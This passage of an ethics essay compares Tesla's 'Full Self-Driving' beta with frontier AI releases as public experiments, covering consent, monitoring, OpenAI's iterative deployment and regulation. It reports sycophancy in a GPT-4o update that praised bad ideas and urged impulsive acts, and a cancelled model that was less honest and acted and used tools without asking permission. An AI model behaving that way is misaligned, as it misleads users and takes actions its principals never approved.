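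### Regulators who did not object

Tesla's defenders can point out that Tesla had told both NHTSA and California's DMV about the beta, that neither stopped it, and that federal law required no approval in advance. On this view, the public had already decided, through its institutions, to let new car technology onto the road first and correct it afterwards.

But letting something happen is different from approving it. An ethics board approves a study after examining the plan and judging the risk acceptable. NHTSA promised only to monitor the beta, and the DMV decided only that its testing rules did not apply. Neither agency announced that it had found the software safe enough to test around pedestrians. Tesla also can't easily claim that California consented, because it had argued that the beta fell outside the permit process through which the state gives or refuses consent. Selika Josiah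 Talbott, a former motor-vehicle regulator, told Consumer Reports that the Department of Transportation seemed to have "blinders on" about Tesla.

The recall of February 2023 came closer to approval. By then NHTSA had examined how the beta drove, objected to four kinds of behaviour and allowed the software to stay in use after an update. That was a judgement about risk by an accountable public body, but it came 28 months after the first release. The premise that Tesla had no substitute consent seems correct for those 28 months and more debatable afterwards.

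### Containment, monitoring and the power to stop

Consent is only part of what makes a test acceptable. Van de Poel drew up 16 conditions for introducing experimental technology, adapting them from the Common Rule and two international codes of medical ethics. A strong enough reason can override any of them. One condition is approval by a democratically legitimate body, and five of the others matter most for the beta.

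Tesla did best on the ability to stop the experiment, because it could change the software in every car over the internet and had once done so within days. In 2023, however, it let owners keep using the beta while they waited for the recall update.

The beta also expanded gradually at first, which van de Poel recommends because it limits harm and improves learning. But it then grew to well over 100,000 drivers while the software still had the faults that led to the 2023 recall.

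Tesla's monitoring record is mixed. It collected more data from its customers' cars than most experimenters could hope to get, but took seven months to report a pedestrian's death.

The beta's safeguards were weak. Tesla knew that the beta could not recognise some common hazards, and relied on drivers to deal with them. Jake Fisher, who runs Consumer Reports' car tests, said that Tesla should at least monitor drivers in real time, since "just asking people to pay attention isn't enough".

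The beta did worst on distributing risks and benefits fairly. Tesla got the purchase price and better software, and the owner got the feature. Bystanders shared the risk, but their only benefit was the prospect of safer roads later.

### Lives lost to delay

The best argument for what Tesla did rests on that prospect. Developers can't finish self-driving software in a laboratory, because streets are too unpredictable. Goedicke and colleagues, who want stricter rules, concede this and mention a Google test car that met a woman in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck with a broom. More than 39,000 Americans die in crashes each year. If self-driving cars eventually prevented half of those deaths, reaching that point a month later would mean about 1,600 more deaths.

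Bruce Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* (2025) contains two opposing uses of the medical analogy. A neurosurgeon, arguing for a rapid expansion of driverless cars, pointed out that doctors end a trial early when a treatment works so well that withholding it would be unethical. Someone who had co-written a book on autonomous driving replied that a drug trial with as many deaths as these road tests would have been stopped, and that a drug company can't excuse the deaths by saying that people die of cancer anyway. Several of Schneier's readers objected that a trial should be judged by whether more people die with the treatment than without it. They were right, but that comparison needs a control group and someone independent who can see the data, and the beta had neither.

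A 2016 study by the research organisation RAND, which Schneier quotes, shows how much driving a proof of safety would take. American drivers were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If software is exactly that deadly, its chance of covering *n* miles without a death is e^(−1.09*n*/100,000,000). To be 95% confident that it is safer, testers need a run without deaths so long that equally deadly software would manage it only 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives:

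*n* = ln(20) ÷ (1.09/100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

With one death along the way, the figure rises to about 435 million.

A customer fleet could cover the 275 million miles with far less driving per car than Tesla's employee fleet. Each of the 753 employee cars in the programme in March 2021 would have needed to drive about 365,000 miles, while half a million customers would need to drive 550 miles each. But these would be supervised miles, which can't show that the software is safe on its own. After every major update, it is also unclear whether the earlier miles still count. RAND concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" and need other methods as well. The calculation also means that when Tesla handed the beta to customers, it could not have had statistical proof that the software was as safe as a human driver.

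The argument from delay therefore justifies testing on public roads. It justifies testing by untrained customers only if they helped produce safe software sooner than trained safety drivers could have, and there is little evidence that they did. Waymo, which used trained drivers, now runs a far larger driverless fleet than Tesla, although it started years earlier and uses more sensors. Tesla could also have run the software in the background while customers drove, and recorded where its choices differed from theirs. This would have exposed many faults without endangering anyone, though it could not have shown how other road users react to the software's driving.

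Even if Tesla needed customers to test the software, it could have given bystanders more protection. Applying for a permit might have taken months, but monitoring drivers' attention from the start and publishing crash and takeover data would have delayed the software very little. The argument that delay leads to more deaths is therefore a poor reason for leaving out those two safeguards.

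## Is releasing a frontier AI model the same kind of test?

The comparison between Tesla's beta and the release of frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) goes back at least to Mims's *For Chat-Based AI, We Are All Once Again Tech Companies’ Guinea Pigs* (2023), a Wall Street Journal column. Microsoft had just added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, using technology from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Within two weeks, more than a million people in 169 countries had access. Mims called this a massive experiment on the public and wrote that technology companies had "used this playbook before", citing Tesla's use of customers' cars to gather data for "Full Self-Driving". Mims had already described Tesla's drivers and anyone who met their cars on the road as guinea pigs in *In Self-Driving-Car Road Test, We Are the Guinea Pigs* (2018).

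OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had defended releasing tools "while still somewhat broken". He argued that OpenAI needed plenty of outside input and repeated attempts to get them right, much as Musk had argued that Tesla's staff could not test everything themselves. Sarah Bird of Microsoft's responsible AI team gave Mims another reason for urgency, that other developers might build the same technology less responsibly. The companies also had a commercial motive to release first, since they gained a lead by using people's prompts and the chatbots' answers to improve their models.

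Celeste Kidd, a psychologist at Berkeley, compared this to putting a possible carcinogen in drinking water to see whether it causes cancer: "After, you can't take it back". Her research suggests that people learning about something new form a lasting opinion within a short period. If so, a company that corrects a chatbot's false answer may not change the beliefs of people who have already read it. The analogy is weaker when it comes to choice, because people can't avoid drinking water but could choose not to use Bing.

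Mark Riedl, who studies AI at Georgia Tech, thought the release was premature and said that new drugs and new modes of transport have to meet standards that don't exist for AI. That is true of drugs, but no federal standard covered the FSD beta's city driving.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the AI startup Hugging Face, expected "a lot of harms" but still thought the experiment might be worth running, because it was better for people to know the harms were coming. He also preferred that Microsoft run it rather than a startup, because he thought Microsoft would fix problems once press coverage got bad enough. Relying on bad press gives journalists a regulator's job, but they can only report harms that somebody notices.

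### Later critics

Most later critics who call AI releases experiments don't mention Tesla. Irina Raicu's *This Is An Experimental Blog Post* (April 2023) imagines a company releasing revived mammoths into city neighbourhoods and porcelain shops because tests in zoos would not give a complete picture. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, accused OpenAI of "reckless experimenting on the public" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). *Safeguarding AI* (2024), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, recommends testing AI systems mainly in the lab rather than after release.

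In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, Missy Cummings, an engineer who had advised NHTSA on safety, compared driving automation from Tesla and other companies with ChatGPT. Her argument was about oversight rather than consent. Both kinds of AI make statistical guesses and fail in ways that are hard to predict, so she wanted regulators to set operating limits and issue permits. But she thought calling for even a pause on AI was irresponsible.

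### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

OpenAI releases models in steps, studies how people use them, and applies what it learns to the next model and its safeguards, a policy it calls "iterative deployment". OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that this approach reveals real misuse, gives society time to adapt and lets people benefit sooner. The argument depends on AI improving gradually, so that experience with one model is a good guide to the next.

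The argument that release gives people time to adapt is stronger for AI than it would have been for Tesla. A school can change its exams once teachers have seen what a chatbot can do, whereas a cyclist can do little to prepare for software that may steer a car across her path. But people who never chose to use the models also have to adapt, so anyone who makes this argument accepts that releases affect them.

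OpenAI accepts some limits to the policy. It calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and says it may restrict a model to trusted users or controlled settings if the risks become unacceptable. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) called iterative deployment one of the most important things OpenAI had figured out, but not its only safety strategy. He expected periods when the company would have to solve serious safety problems with governments before going further. He also wrote that key decisions about AI should be made democratically and not by AI labs alone. By that standard, it seems a lab should not decide alone which risks to test on the public.

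Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, told Nolan that the method works best when releases are frequent and each changes little. He doubted that this would hold for OpenAI's future models. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over several months and shared what it learned at each step. OpenAI later attributed this caution to an expectation that AI would advance in a sudden leap. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who had been involved in the release, said it was already iterative deployment. He feared that the company now wanted "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before it would hold a model back. If Brundage is right about GPT-2, a company can learn step by step without giving each new model to everyone at once.

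### Why laboratory tests are not enough

Joost Mollen, the Delft ethicist who described the identification problem in road tests, agrees with OpenAI that some knowledge comes only from real use. In *LLMs beyond the lab* (2025), he points out that benchmarks (standardised tests of a model) mostly test for abilities that researchers already know about, and that a model that scores well may not perform well in a real workplace. No test of the model alone can measure an effect such as lost jobs. Large models are also hard to inspect and may develop abilities that smaller versions lacked.

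Mollen still finds ethical failings in real-world testing. People may not know that they are part of a study, and they can't easily opt out if it takes place at work or in a government office. The identification problem also arises here and can prevent researchers from compensating people they have harmed. Private companies increasingly choose what to study and keep the results. These points apply most directly to deliberate trials, such as a school system testing a chatbot for lesson planning. Mollen sets aside the broader idea that every new technology is a social experiment, so the paper does not show that every model release is research.

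### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, went through both a deliberate trial and a general release. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

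OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's tests before launch. Automated evaluations covered the model's maths, coding, conversation and personality. Safety tests mostly covered what a malicious user could do with the model and how it answered on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Staff who specialised in model behaviour also spent time talking to it. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those for the old one.

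The automated evaluations looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its launch process didn't include a test for it. When the testers' impressions conflicted with the users' ratings, OpenAI went with the ratings.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the problem was clear from user feedback and internal monitoring. That night OpenAI changed the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, which reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

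OpenAI can fairly cite this in favour of iterative deployment, since wide use exposed in three days a fault that its own process had missed. OpenAI also responded much faster than Tesla did to the pedestrian's death in 2023. But the small live test had made the update look good, because people often like being flattered. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it later thought had probably made the sycophancy worse. A Tesla driver knows that something is wrong when the car heads for a row of posts, but a user may not notice that the chatbot has praised a bad idea, and may give it a thumbs-up.

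OpenAI could probably have found this fault without the public. Its expert testers had noticed something, and it began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process after the rollback. It also hadn't announced the update, because it expected the change to be subtle, so users had no particular reason to be wary. Tesla at least told its customers that the beta might do the wrong thing at the worst time.

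### Who is exposed, and whether they agreed

Most people exposed to a chatbot have chosen to use it and accepted its terms, which weakens the comparison with Tesla's bystanders. Accepting terms falls well short of the informed consent that medical research requires, especially when the company changes the model without notice. But an adult who dislikes ChatGPT can stop using it, while pedestrians can't avoid Teslas without staying off the street.

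AI models also affect bystanders, though usually through another person's decision. In 2023 a New York court sanctioned a lawyer who had cited six cases that ChatGPT had invented. Neither the lawyer's client nor the judge had agreed to any terms of use. OpenAI lists scams among the misuses it worries about, and a scam's victim may never have used the model.

The comparison becomes stronger when models act on their own. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was less honest than its predecessors and worse at asking for permission. It would continue tasks without asking the user and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe, according to Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*. If such a model sends emails or changes shared files, it affects people who have not consented, and its user may not find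 out until later.

The case against AI companies is also stronger because some of their users are children. Tesla's testers were licensed drivers, so children encountered the beta only as passengers or bystanders. Children who use chatbots can't give for themselves the informed consent that research ethics requires. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following Florida's suit in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections". As in California's case over the name "Full Self-Driving", the central complaint is that the company misled people about its product, which fits existing law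 more easily than a claim of testing without consent.

### Noticing harm and undoing it

Cummings wrote in 2023 that a language model may give you nonsense but a self-driving car can kill you. The plaintiffs in the lawsuits now dispute the first half of that claim, but most chatbot errors still injure nobody. The risk to a typical user from one conversation is far smaller than the risk to a pedestrian from a car that fails to see her. This weakens both the consent objection and the comparison.

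Diffuse harm is harder to learn from, however. A crash leaves a damaged car and often a police report, whereas a slightly worse decision or a mistaken belief leaves almost nothing for an investigator to find. Small effects can also add up across hundreds of millions of people. For this kind of harm, AI companies have less basis than Tesla for claiming that they will find and fix what goes wrong.

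How easily a company can withdraw a model depends on where the model runs. OpenAI runs ChatGPT on computers it controls, so it could replace GPT-4o for everyone in about a day. In recall 23V-085, Tesla let owners keep using the faulty version while they waited. On this point a hosted model compares well with the beta. Mollen doubts that companies can repair a language model as precisely as a car, and OpenAI did go back to an old version of GPT-4o rather than repair the new one. But the contrast with cars is weaker for FSD, which also relies on trained neural networks.

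Some companies instead publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which lets anyone with suitable computers run and modify it. They can release a better version later but can't recall the copies people have already downloaded. In this respect, publishing weights is worse than anything in Tesla's case. *Ethical procedures for responsible experimental evaluation of AI-based education interventions* (Dekker, Bredeweg and colleagues, 2025) adapts Van de Poel's conditions for experimental technology to AI in schools. One of those conditions is being able to stop the experiment, which the developer can't do once others hold the weights.

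### Tests before release, and regulators

OpenAI publishes reports on its safety tests for major new models, while Tesla published no performance data on the early beta. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that tests before release can stop a product. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI had promised to treat problems such as deception as reasons to block a launch, and it did so here. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) linked the decision to a wider industry push to slow development until safety measures catch up. These differences count against treating the two cases as the same, although OpenAI decided for itself what to test and what counted as a failure.

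AI companies do worse than Tesla at expanding access gradually. Tesla took a little over two years to go from a small group of customers to several hundred thousand. OpenAI took two days to extend the GPT-4o update from a small test group to a service with hundreds of millions of users. Dekker and colleagues suggest a stricter approach for schools, based on the car industry's levels of automation. They recommend staged testing for tools that a teacher supervises closely, and would require it once the teacher hands some of the oversight to the software.

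NHTSA never approved the beta in advance, but it could require a recall, and no American agency has comparable powers over AI models. The closest thing to substitute consent came in June 2026, when OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to selected partners at the Trump administration's request. Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026). The government was more involved before this release than NHTSA had been with Tesla, but the executive order behind the review made participation voluntary for companies.

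The European Union's AI Act sets conditions for testing high-risk AI in real-world settings outside official "sandboxes", which are supervised test programmes. According to Mollen's summary, companies must obtain informed consent, protect vulnerable people, delete the personal data of anyone who withdraws, and register a test plan and submit it to the authorities. But these rules cover pre-market trials of systems for uses that the Act classes as high-risk. They would probably not have applied to the GPT-4o update, which changed a general chatbot already on sale.

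In the United States, outside auditors are the next step. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire such auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies must choose their auditors first. An auditor hired by a company may well find faults that the company has missed, but can't consent to a test on the public's behalf.
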